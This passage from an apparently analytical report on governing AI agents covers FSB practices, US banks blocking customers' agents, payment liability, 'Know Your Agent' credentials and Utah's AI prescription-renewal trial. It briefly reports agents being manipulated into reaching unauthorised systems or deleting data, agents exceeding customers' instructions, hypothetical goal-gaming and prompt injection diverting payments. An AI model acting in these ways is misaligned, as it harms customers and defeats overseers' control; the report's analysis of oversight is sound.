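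CNIL and CIANum note that some writers want the Act to mention agents explicitly. A definition alone would achieve little, because the loan agent already falls under the Act and the payment agent would still be outside Annex III. Clarifying when a user's request changes a system's purpose and which updates count as significant would help more. The European Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary", although it has sought outside help with evaluating their safety and security. It must also issue guidelines on Articles 25 and 26, which it could use to answer the question about purpose without another change to the law.

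## The Financial Stability Board's practices for agents in finance

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setting bodies. National supervisors mostly examine one firm at a time, but the FSB also has to consider what happens when many firms use similar agents, because those agents could all fail or react the same way at once. In August 2026, Andrew Bailey warned in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* that markets were vulnerable to a disorderly correction, and cautioned about the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.

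The FSB published a consultation draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) on 10 June, took comments until 22 July, and released the final version on 15 October. Both versions contain 12 practices, four on governing AI across a firm and eight on managing particular uses. The practices cover all types of AI and financial institutions, and include some advice specific to agents.

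### Legal force

The practices are not binding. The FSB calls them a "menu", says they don't establish an international standard, and reminds firms that they must still comply with local law. Smaller firms and low-risk uses may need only some of the practices.

The FSB's practices may still affect how supervisors behave. The law firm Skadden expects this in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) and advises firms to compare their own governance with the practices. That expectation is reasonable because the authorities whose work the FSB coordinates also inspect banks, and a supervisor with no guidance of its own on agents could easily borrow questions from the FSB.

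Large firms would benefit if supervisors used the same questions, because a bank with offices in Singapore, London and New York already has to follow three quite different approaches to agents. In its response, GFMA (2026), a trade association for global financial markets, welcomed the FSB's efforts towards a "globally consistent and coordinated approach". Voluntary practices can encourage consistency, but they can't stop a country from adding its own requirements.

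### What changed between June and October

The FSB strengthened its advice on agents in the final version. It called for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB attributed the changes to comments on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) adds that the revisions also covered documentation, transparency and outside suppliers.

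The October change to approval triggers is mainly one of emphasis, since the June draft already suggested human approval for high-risk actions, for steps outside an agent's original scope and for transactions above a certain value. Those suggestions appeared in a long list of steps that some firms take, so a firm could easily have treated them as optional.

In June the FSB suggested that firms adapt their human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It dropped that idea from the final version and instead told firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways, The Express Tribune reported.

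An employee told to reduce the number of open complaints knows that closing them unread would be wrong, but an agent might do it because it meets the goal as written. Some staff controls also work well for agents, such as spending limits and cancelling access when a job ends. Others work because employees fear dismissal or understand what their manager meant, and a firm shouldn't rely on either with an agent.

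### How far firms have adopted agents

In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of respondents in the financial sector reported active use of agents, according to Allwork.Space's *Global Regulators Push Banks to Treat AI Agents More Like Synthetic Employees* (2026). More than half of these adopters, 29% of respondents, were still piloting agents, while the other 23% had gone further.

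The FSB found that banks were more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions than for operations and risk management. It saw little evidence of generative AI trading fully autonomously, although firms were exploring agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare orders.

Its most detailed example of an agent in use comes from a large international bank, whose systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day. The agent looks for new patterns of fraud and proposes rules to detect them, and the fraud team approves every rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by over 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier. The agent contributed to this fall, but its share can't be determined from the comparison because other defences and fraudsters'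 behaviour may also have changed.

The design is good because people approve a few rules rather than millions of payments a day. But each approval matters more, since a badly written rule could block thousands of honest customers. Reviewers should therefore test each rule on past transactions before accepting it.

DIGIT describes another case study, in which a large life insurer tested its agents. The testers could manipulate the agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. A test like this is weak evidence of how often agents do such things in normal use.

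### What the practices ask of a firm with agents

Four of the FSB's headings for agent risks closely match those in Singapore's general framework. The FSB adds that these risks can materialise "at great speed".

The draft separates an AI system's materiality, meaning its importance to the firm's critical operations and legal duties, from its risk. An agent that files documents may be immaterial because the firm could manage without it for weeks, but it is still high-risk if it can open every customer's records. A firm that ranked its agents only by importance would probably give this one too little attention.

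Several other practices have specific consequences for agents:

| Practice | What the June draft suggests for agents |
|---|---|
| Strategic direction | The board may rule out some uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical areas |
| Risk management | An inventory can list each agent's tools, components and guardrails |
| Explainability | Logs should show intermediate decisions as well as the final output |
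| Performance | Tests should cover whether the agent's actions were appropriate, even if it reached its goal |
| Human oversight | Staff who didn't build the agent should monitor it after launch |
| Cybersecurity | Agents and any sub-agents should have the minimum permissions they need |

Some banks reuse one agent for several jobs and "certify" it for use within defined boundaries. This avoids repeated reviews, but a certificate for one job can give false assurance about another. An agent certified to read account balances for customer service may reveal too much if a marketing team reuses it. The inventory should therefore record the permitted uses alongside the certificate.

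In its response to the consultation, JPMorgan Chase asked for more detail on agent identity. The bank argued that firms should be able to attribute an agent's actions and distinguish them from those of people or ordinary software, and it called this attribution the foundation of its other proposed controls. For example, an approval trigger can't apply to an agent's payments if the payment system records them under an employee's name.

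The FSB's draft also uses familiar terms in its own way. It reserves "human-in-the-loop" for when a person approves every decision. Under "human-on-the-loop", a person may intervene only periodically, which is looser oversight than the American OCC describes. Because the labels alone could mislead, a bank that reports to several supervisors should say who can stop an agent and how quickly.

### How a firm could set an approval trigger

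Suppose an insurer wants an agent to settle 1,000 home insurance claims a day. It estimates that the agent wrongly pays 1% of claims, that a review takes ten minutes, and that reviewers cost £30 an hour. It then compares the expected loss with the cost of review for claims of different sizes. (All the figures are invented.)

| Size of claim | Claims a day | Average payment | Expected wrong payments a day | Cost of reviewing them all |
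|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under £500 | 800 | £200 | £1,600 | £4,000 |
| £500 to £5,000 | 180 | £1,500 | £2,700 | £900 |
| Over £5,000 | 20 | £12,000 | £2,400 | £100 |

Reviewing the largest claims is clearly worthwhile. Reviewing the middle group covers its cost if reviewers catch at least a third of the wrong payments. Reviewing the small claims would cost more than it saved, even if reviewers caught every mistake. The insurer might therefore set the trigger at £500, which sends 200 claims a day to about five full-time reviewers.

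As with the supplier payments in Singapore, a limit on each payment isn't enough, so the insurer also needs triggers for the total paid to one customer and for changes to bank details. Refused claims need separate treatment, because a wrongful refusal appears as a saving in the table but can leave a family unable to repair its roof. The insurer could require a person to confirm every refusal.

The calculation also depends on the error rate staying at 1%. If a supplier's update raised it to 20%, the insurer would lose £32,000 a day on small claims alone. Checking 50 random small claims each day would almost certainly reveal the problem, because the chance that all 50 were correct would be about 1 in 70,000 (0.8^50). The FSB's draft includes triggers for changing the form of oversight when performance changes. Here, several errors in the daily sample could automatically send all claims to a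 person until the insurer finds the cause.

The payment system should enforce the triggers, and the June draft suggests restricting agents' direct access to that system. The insurer would compare reviewers' decisions with later complaints and adjust the triggers, since the first estimates will probably be wrong. It would also look for reviewers who approve everything, as the FSB advises.

### Capability, access and intended authority

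A 2026 paper by the Dubai Financial Services Authority and Cambridge researchers distinguishes an agent's capability from its access and its intended authority, which is a useful way to check such limits. The paper includes a disclaimer that it is not regulatory guidance, so it creates no new duties for firms in Dubai.

Capability is what the insurer's agent is able to do, such as writing and running code. Access covers the systems it can reach. Intended authority is what the insurer means it to do, which is to settle home insurance claims. Trouble is most likely when access exceeds intended authority. For example, if home and life insurance records are in the same database, the agent might be able to read life insurance records without authorisation until the insurer removes its access to them.

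An agent's capability matters because it can change without the insurer deciding anything. A newer model with the same credentials and instructions may find a route into a system that the old one never found, so the insurer should repeat its access tests after a model update, even if the agent's job stays the same.

The Dubai paper also covers recovery from tasks that an agent leaves half-finished. Suppose the claims agent pays a customer £400 and crashes before it marks the claim as settled. If the insurer simply restarts the agent, it may pay again. If staff cancel the task, the records may show an unpaid claim even though the customer has been paid.

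To recover safely, the insurer needs to know which steps took effect, and the payment system is a better source for this than the agent's memory. If each payment has a unique reference, the payment system can reject a second attempt. Staff can then finish the remaining steps or reverse the completed ones. Some steps can't be reversed, such as sending a letter that has already reached the customer, and these need a correction, such as a second letter. The insurer should plan the recovery steps before launch, because a fault that stops one claim halfway may stop hundreds.

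### Shared dependence on a few suppliers

A firm can follow all of these practices well and still contribute to a wider failure. The FSB says the supply of cloud services, hardware and AI models is often highly concentrated, and that some companies operate at several of these levels. Its chapter on risks doesn't measure the concentration, but the index described earlier gives some indication of it: nearly all of the 30 agents relied on three model families.

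Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance of losing their agents on any given day. If they share one supplier, they will all lose their agents together on 1% of days, or three to four times a year, whereas with separate suppliers that fail independently, this will practically never happen. Each bank's risk assessment would look the same in both cases because its own risk is 1% either way.

Backup plans can have the same flaw. Each bank may have successfully tested a switch to a second supplier, but if all ten switch in the same hour, that supplier may not have enough computing capacity.

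According to DIGIT, the final practices for firms include considering supply chain concentration and business continuity. This helps a bank that depends too heavily on one supplier, but a bank has little reason to pick a less popular model for the sake of the financial system, because it would bear the drawbacks alone and share the benefit with other banks. A supervisor could at least measure how much banks depend on the same models by asking every bank which model each of its important agents uses and which one it would switch to.

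### Similar agents that react alike

Firms that rely on the same models, data or infrastructure may also behave alike, which the FSB warns could amplify herding and worsen market stress. For example, suppose 40 companies use agents to manage their cash, and each keeps £25 million at the same medium-sized bank. If a false report appeared that the bank was in trouble, each agent might recommend moving the money, which would be prudent for one company. If all 40 did so, they would withdraw £1 billion, perhaps within minutes, and a healthy bank could run short of cash.

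None of the companies would find this problem by testing its own agent, because each agent works properly. Approval triggers would help somewhat, since 40 treasurers take longer to act than 40 agents and one of them might call the bank. But the treasurers would read the same report and the same recommendation. People caused bank runs long before AI, so the new danger is mostly how fast agents act and how closely their reasoning could match.

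Joint exercises are a better test. Supervisors could give several firms' agents the same false report in a simulated market and measure their combined response. The June draft encourages firms to take part in collaborative testing but doesn't describe this kind of exercise.

### Failures faster than people can respond

The FSB considers it impractical for people to monitor agents' decisions in real time as the use of agents grows. It suggests that other AI systems could do some of the monitoring and alert a person when something looks wrong, though the firm would remain accountable. Automated monitoring is probably unavoidable for agents that act thousands of times an hour, but a monitoring system can miss the same errors as the agent, so firms also need fixed limits, such as a cap on the total value of trades per minute.

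Firms also need a way to stop their agents. The FSB's draft covers both complete shutdown and a gradual return from autonomous to human operation, and the choice can affect other firms. Competitors can take over the business if one trading firm switches off its agents, but if 30 firms do so in the same minute in response to the same alarm, buyers may disappear just when many traders want to sell. Reducing the size of each agent's trades in stages would be safer for the market, although a firm whose agent is losing money will want to stop it at once.

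These market scenarios are still forecasts, because the FSB found little fully autonomous trading. Dependence on a few suppliers is a more immediate problem because it already exists and affects agents that do more routine work. British and European authorities can oversee critical technology suppliers directly, but a single model developer may serve banks in dozens of countries. The FSB can't give such a developer orders, but it is well placed to help authorities combine what they know about it.

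## Customers' own agents at the bank: access, identity and liability

An organisation that deploys an agent can test it, limit its tools and switch it off, and most guidance assumes that it will. A bank can do none of this with a customer's own agent. It may not know the agent is there, because software that signs in with the customer's password can look just like the customer. The bank can only decide whether to let the agent in and what to let it do. In October 2026, several of the largest American banks decided to keep such agents out of customers' accounts, or at least to stop them from moving money.

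### The American banks' restrictions

On an earnings call on 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let just any outside agent into its systems, adding, "You don't want rogue agents." The chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, said the bank blocks some of the credential-sharing services that let agents move money. According to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026), the executives also warned that customers could be liable if an agent using their login did something they didn't want. Faridi's *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (2026) reports Dimon's view that unrestricted access would endanger the bank as well as its customers.

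Besides JPMorgan, the firms restricting agents include Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and Charles Schwab, according to *US banks block AI agents amid fears of unauthorized access* (Sunil, 2026). Citigroup doesn't let outside agents log in to accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms, though customers can still give approved providers read-only access. Bank of America limits agents' access to deposit accounts. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a human to authorise any money leaving an account, and said the bank was working out who would be liable for payments that AI authorises.

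On 22 October, Axios reported that major banks had found outside agents operating in customers' accounts and that some seemed to be exceeding their instructions. The customers had let the agents use their logins, and some agents had contacted the banks' call centres. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms, so the report is weak evidence of how often agents exceed their instructions.

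But the banks' case doesn't depend on that report, because an agent with a customer's password can usually do anything the customer can, including empty the account.

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Sunil cites a Financial Times report that banks worry about agents moving customers' idle cash into accounts that pay more. A customer with $10,000 in an account that pays nothing misses out on $400 a year in interest if another account pays 4%. Few people check rates every week, but an agent could. In 2025, fintech companies accused JPMorgan of restricting competition when it planned to charge them for access to customers' data. The same complaint applies to a bank that blocks every agent except its own.

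The security argument still seems the stronger of the two. Singapore's central bank has no deposits to lose to a rival, yet its managing director also advises people not to give agents their logins. But the argument supports a ban on shared passwords much better than a permanent ban on agents. A bank that cites security should offer a safer way to give agents access, as JPMorgan says it is trying to do. Read-only access, which many banks already give to budgeting services such as Quicken, is a reasonable first step. It would let an agent find a better savings rate and leave the customer to move the money herself.

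A block is also hard to enforce. EconoTimes describes the difficulty of recognising when software, rather than the owner, is using an account. A bank can block the servers of a known service, but an agent that runs in the customer's own browser uses her computer and internet connection. The bank could look for inhumanly fast typing, but this might also lock out people who use password managers or software for the blind. A block may therefore catch mainly the agents that identify themselves, which would reward developers whose agents imitate people.

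### What the OCC's framework covers

The OCC, a US bank supervisor, published its framework for examiners less than two weeks after the Axios report. It designed the framework for evaluating banks' own use of AI. Much of it fits a customer's agent poorly, because a bank can't define the purpose of an agent it didn't choose or test one it has never seen.

According to Morrison Foerster, a bank's operational resilience plans for handling failures may address "external SI agents that interact through bank channels" (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"). An examiner could therefore ask how the bank would detect thousands of customers' agents making the same mistake, and whether it could stop the agents without locking out the customers.

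The framework sets no expectations, so it doesn't require banks to admit agents or to block them. It also doesn't specify who pays for an agent's mistake. The OCC (2026) intends to update the document regularly and could add more, but liability to customers depends mainly on payment law, which an examiner's guide can't change. Britain's FCA raises the issue more directly. According to Albu, it asks firms to consider the liabilities they could incur by accepting agents' payments, including those from a digital wallet that an agent controls.

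### Whether the agent is authorised

A customer who gives an agent her password and a task has authorised it to act for her, but her bank may still prohibit it. Many banks' rules require customers to sign in themselves, so an agent that signs in for them breaks those rules.

In the United States, the company behind the agent may also be breaking the law. *Facebook v Power Ventures*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2016, concerned a company that entered people's Facebook accounts with their consent. The court held that this consent was enough at first, but that the company violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing after Facebook had written to tell it to stop. The judges compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The friend's permission doesn't entitle that person to return after the bank has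 thrown them out. A bank that had told an agent company to stay away could make much the same argument, though a court might treat an agent running on the customer's own computer differently.

American law is more helpful to agents that only read accounts. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their own financial data, but this right doesn't cover payments. The Act's definition of a consumer includes "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual, though Congress can't have had AI agents in mind. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued detailed rules on the right in 2024 and began reconsidering them in 2025.

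European and British banks have less freedom to refuse outside services access to accounts. Payment law in both places lets a licensed company start payments from a customer's account with her consent, and the bank needs an objective reason, such as suspected fraud, to deny it access. A bank there couldn't ban every outside service from making payments, as Citigroup does on its digital platforms. An agent company without a licence has no right to this access, and it may need authorisation to offer the service at all.

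None of this settles whether a particular payment was authorised. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation, but the existing rules give fairly clear answers in some cases.

### A $200 ticket that costs $2,000

A traveller gives an agent the login to her bank account and tells it to buy a plane ticket for $200. The agent misreads the fare page and pays a genuine airline $2,000. Her contract with the airline is probably valid. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. If she notices quickly, she may be able to cancel the ticket. Otherwise, she will probably ask her bank to reimburse her.

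In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, including debit card payments. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and she gets no benefit from it. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone she gave the means of access, unless she has told the bank that this person is no longer authorised. Under the official commentary, this exclusion makes the customer fully liable when a relative or co-worker exceeds the authority she gave, so on this reading the traveller bears the whole loss.

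Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so software doesn't qualify. A court could treat the agent as the traveller's tool, in which case she started the transfer herself and it can't be unauthorised. Or it could treat the company that runs the agent as the person to whom she gave access. She probably pays either way. Her most useful step is to tell the bank immediately that the agent no longer has her permission, because the bank is responsible for transfers made after that.

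If a thief steals her login from the agent company, she is much better protected. She didn't give the thief access, so her loss is normally limited to $50 if she reports the theft within two business days of learning of it. Carelessness with her password doesn't raise that limit. Prompt injection doesn't clearly fit either case. If hidden text on a web page makes the agent pay a criminal, the criminal caused the transfer but never held the login. The traveller can argue that this is still theft, while the bank can reply that the transfer came from an agent she had given access to.

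European law intervenes earlier. The second Payment Services Directive requires strong customer authentication for most electronic payments. The customer must provide at least two of three kinds of proof: something she knows (such as a password), something she has (such as her phone) and something she is (such as her fingerprint). For online payments, her approval must also be linked to a specific amount and payee. The traveller's phone would therefore show $2,000 and the airline's name before any money moved. If the agent changed the amount after she had approved $200, her approval would no longer be valid.

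This is an approval trigger written into law, and it has the usual weakness that if she taps "approve" without reading, she has still authorised the payment. She may also have put the airline on a list of trusted payees, for which the bank can skip the check. An agent that knows her password and can read the codes on her phone might complete both steps itself. The bank would then argue that she had consented through the agent or, failing that, that giving it her password and access to the codes was gross negligence. A grossly negligent customer bears the whole loss from an unauthorised payment, whereas others normally bear at most €50.

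British rules come from the same directive and work similarly, with a limit of £35 instead of €50. Since October 2024, payment firms in Britain have also had to reimburse most consumers whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The scheme doesn't cover the expensive ticket, because the airline deceived nobody. It might not cover a transfer the agent made to a fake ticket shop either, because it is for people whom a fraudster has deceived, and the fraudster would have deceived only the agent.

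The table compares the likely results. Legislators wrote these rules without AI agents in mind, so courts may read some of them differently.

| What happens | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent overspends at a genuine airline | The traveller bears the loss | She should see the amount first; if she approves it, she bears the loss | As in the EU |
| A thief steals her login from the agent company | She loses $50 at most if she reports it promptly | She loses €50 at most, unless she was grossly negligent | She loses £35 at most, with the same exception |
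| A fake shop tricks the agent into making a bank transfer | She probably bears the loss | She probably bears the loss if she approved it | She may get the money back, if deceiving her agent counts as deceiving her |

European and British law also give customers a refund right that suits payments by agents unusually well. If a customer authorises a payment through the seller without fixing the exact amount, and the seller then takes more than she could reasonably have expected, she can ask her bank for a refund within eight weeks. Hotels and car hire companies take payments like this. The right wouldn't apply if the traveller had approved exactly $2,000, but it might if she had let a travel site charge her card for whatever ticket the agent chose. The bank would then have to consider whether $2,000 was a reasonable price for the trip she wanted, given her past spending and the circumstances.

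An agent can also type the wrong account number. British banks check whether the recipient's name matches the account and warn the payer if it doesn't, as euro-area banks have done since October 2025. A person can then stop and phone the recipient, but an agent may click through the warning to finish its task. If the transfer goes ahead despite the warning, the bank generally has to help trace the money but doesn't have to replace it. Banks that allow agents should therefore send these warnings to the customer's phone, where the agent can't dismiss them.

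### Know Your Agent

Many of these difficulties arise because the agent uses the customer's credentials. The proposed solution is to give the agent its own credentials, which show whose agent it is, what it may do and for how long. NIST considers the same idea for agents in general in its paper on agent identity.

On 19 November 2026, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, announced that the central bank would facilitate a "Know Your Agent" protocol for finance. The name recalls "know your customer", the checks banks make before opening an account. The protocol is meant to help a financial institution establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate before deciding which transactions to allow, according to *MAS to develop Know Your Agent protocol for finance* (Tan, 2026). Chia said that some institutions are building interfaces for agents, but many have yet to set terms or channels for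 them.

MAS has announced the aim but not a finished design. The traveller's purchase shows how such a protocol could work:

1. She signs in to her bank herself and creates a mandate. It allows one named agent to buy one plane ticket for up to $250 by Friday.
2. The bank records the mandate and links it to the agent's digital key. With this key, the agent can sign requests in a way that others can check but not forge.
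3. The agent finds a ticket and sends the bank a signed request with the price and the airline's name.
4. The bank checks the signature, the date, the price and the type of seller. It accepts a request for $200 and refuses one for $2,000 or sends it to her phone.
5. After the purchase, the mandate expires. She could also have cancelled it earlier without changing her password.

The mandate has to limit the number of tickets as well as the price, or an agent could mistakenly buy the $200 ticket ten times.

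Payment companies began building similar schemes in 2025. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent a token to use in place of the card number. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has approved agents sign their requests to a shop's website, so the shop can distinguish them from malicious bots. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, whose early supporters included Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, separates what the user asked for from what the agent put in the basket. If the user is present, she signs the final basket. Otherwise, she signs her instructions in advance, including conditions such as a maximum price, and the agent has to shop within them.

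Recording the request separately from the basket helps in a dispute. If the signed request allowed $250 and the basket cost $2,000, the agent or one of the companies that should have checked it was at fault. If the request allowed $3,000, the traveller has a much weaker complaint. If the traveller had instead shared a password with the agent, the bank would see only that someone logged in and paid.

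These schemes could also concentrate power, because whoever issues the credentials decides which agents can do business. A bank or card network might approve its own agent quickly and a rival's slowly. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make such favoritism harder. It is also less likely under Singapore's plan, because a central bank has less interest than a card network in which company's agent succeeds.

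### What the credentials cannot prove

A valid signature proves that a request came from something holding the agent's key and that nobody altered it on the way. The mandate proves what the customer agreed to and when. Together they would stop the $2,000 purchase if the bank enforces the limit.

They don't prove that the agent understood her. If she wants to fly to San José in Costa Rica and the agent buys a $190 ticket to San Jose in California, the agent, price, seller and date all pass. A more detailed mandate could name the airport, but she would have to foresee this mistake, and specifying everything in advance would save her little work over booking the ticket herself. For purchases that are hard to reverse, it is safer to show her the final basket and ask for her approval.

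A signature doesn't prove that the agent is still under the customer's control, since prompt injection can hijack an agent without changing its key. The company behind the agent may also have replaced the underlying model since the bank's approval. A narrow mandate limits the damage in both cases, so banks have good reason to offer narrow mandates by default.

Customers may prefer broad mandates. A customer tired of approval requests might allow "travel, up to $3,000 a month", which would cover the overpriced ticket. The mandate could then leave her worse off in a dispute, because the bank would hold her signed permission for the payment. A narrow mandate could improve her position, even though Regulation E makes her liable for an agent that exceeds its authority unless she has told the bank that the agent is no longer authorised. If the bank recorded a $250 limit, she can argue that she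 told it in advance not to accept anything larger.

This suggests a fair way to divide losses. The bank should pay if it lets through a payment outside the mandate, since it had the limit and could have checked the payment against it. For a mistake within the mandate, such as the ticket to the wrong San José, the company that offers the agent can usually best prevent a repeat, because neither the bank nor the airline saw the original instruction. Payment law doesn't currently make the company bear that loss, and its terms of service may exclude liability for it. A bank could admit the agent only if the company agrees to compensate customers for such mistakes, which would protect them better than a credential alone.

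## Health care: Utah's trial of autonomous prescription renewals

Financial rules mostly govern how a firm treats its customers and controls its risks, so a bank can use an agent if it still meets those duties. Medical rules often specify who may do the work. Most state laws on medicine and pharmacy in the United States assume that a licensed human issues each prescription, according to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. Software can't hold a licence, so using an AI agent to prescribe breaks these laws however well the agent performs.

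Utah has relaxed this rule for a trial. On 6 January 2026, the state announced an agreement that lets an AI system from Doctronic, a health technology start-up, renew existing prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The system is eventually meant to do this without a doctor approving each renewal. Seven months later, doctors were still approving every one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

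### How a state can suspend a rule

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator relaxes specified rules so that a company can test a product under supervision. Utah's legislature created one for AI in 2024 and put a new Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in charge of it. The Office negotiates "regulatory mitigation agreements" with companies. If an agreement suspends another agency's rule, the head of that agency must also sign it, according to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

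For Doctronic, the other agency was the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses Utah's doctors. All three parties signed in October 2025, although the published document is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). The agreement allows Doctronic's system to send renewal authorisations directly to pharmacists, and the Division promises not to take action against the company for doing so without a licence. The Division also waives some telehealth rules, including a duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients, and won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the system handled.

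That last promise weakens one of the Office's main assurances. The Office says that every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, so a practitioner is accountable for each order, and that these doctors' licensing standards haven't changed. But under the agreement, a doctor who never dealt with the patient has little reason to fear losing their licence if the system makes a mistake. The main risk left for the doctor is a lawsuit, because the agreement doesn't limit patients' legal remedies.

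### The terms of the trial

To renew a prescription, a patient verifies her identity and uploads a photo of the label or pill bottle. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, changes in her health and whether the medicine still works. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy. The system's action-space is narrow because it can't start a new medicine or change a dose.

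The system must pass the case to a doctor if the database shows a different dose, the information conflicts, or the patient may have a complication. The patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point.

The original list contained 192 medicines, including statins, antidepressants and contraceptives. It left out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The monitoring exclusion is less strict than it sounds, because the list includes the diabetes drug metformin, and the memorandum mentions a kidney test as relevant to renewing it.

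The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the system has issued it |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Phase 1 has a human in the loop. In phase 2, a doctor who spots a mistake soon enough can still stop the patient from taking the medicine. In phase 3, most renewals will reach patients without a doctor having seen them, and the pharmacist will be the last person who can intervene. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check only 10% of cases in phase 2, much less than the agreement requires.

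The Office has since made it harder to leave phase 1. The original threshold was 250 renewals across all 192 medicines on the list, an average of little more than one each. Now each group of medicines moves to phase 2 separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, and the Office must still approve the move. The published list has nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and women's health. If these are the groups, doctors will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list reaches phase 2.

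Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state. Every month, it reports how many renewals the system accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints. It must also report any harm to patients it learns of, but the agreement sets no deadline. In Utah's newer trials of AI that starts treatments, companies must report severe harm within 24 hours and return to full review by doctors.

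The signed agreement has no insurance clause, but the Office says that its agreements require companies to insure against malpractice involving AI or to cover the risk themselves. Medical Economics (2026) reported that Doctronic had obtained malpractice cover. The company's terms of service, however, disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the Office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals. It now says that companies in the sandbox may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

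The agreement ran for 12 months, until October 2026. Either the Office or Doctronic could end it early for any reason, and extending it required a new decision by the Office.

### The evidence before launch

Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care consultations by telehealth. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans agreed in 99.2%. At launch, Deseret News (2026) reported the company's claim that its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time. The company's own scientists wrote the study, and nobody had reviewed it independently, according to Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

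The bigger problem is that the study tested urgent care rather than prescription renewals. An urgent-care doctor diagnoses someone who feels ill today, while a doctor renewing a blood-pressure drug decides whether it still suits a patient who may feel well. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. Doctronic could have collected this data without much difficulty by running the system on past renewal requests and sending nothing to a pharmacy.

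A high agreement rate on renewals would show that the system judges the available facts much as a doctor would, but not that it has the right facts or that patients stay well. Doctors who review the system's decisions rely largely on the information it gathered. If a patient on a blood thinner forgets to mention a stomach ulcer, the system and the doctor may both wrongly approve the renewal. The American College of Physicians similarly argued in a letter to the chair of Utah's medical board that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe for independent use. To find out whether it is, Utah would need to follow patients after their renewals and compare them with similar patients who renewed in the usual way.

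### Results so far

In May 2026, Utah published results from the trial's first five months. Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of these recommendations. For the other 9%, the first doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the request. At least one doctor found the renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommended renewals.

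The 97% figure is generous because it counts a split decision between the two doctors as agreement with the system. For every 1,000 requests, the system would recommend about 720 renewals. The first doctor would question about 65 of these, and neither doctor would find about 22 of them appropriate on the information available. Not all 22 would cause harm, since a missing detail may turn out to be harmless. But in phase 3, most of them would go to the pharmacy without a doctor seeing them. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, so the Office has started an independent review.

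Utah's agreement with Doctronic lists how often the system's decisions match doctors' decisions as a benchmark but sets no minimum. The state's later agreement with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, requires a match rate above 98% for the first 250 requests and above 99% for the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's early results would miss both thresholds, even on the generous count.

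The system referred the remaining 28% of cases to doctors, who considered 31% of the clinical referrals overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That would be risky, because an unnecessary referral takes some of the patient's time, while a wrong renewal can injure her. It would also make the earlier results less useful, since they come from a system that made more referrals.

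Doctronic also has a financial reason to make fewer referrals. At launch it charged $4 per renewal and offered a free video consultation when the system refused, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Utah becomes first state to allow AI prescription refills* (2026). It normally charges $39 for a consultation. The Office says it writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing from making fewer referrals, but these prices suggest otherwise.

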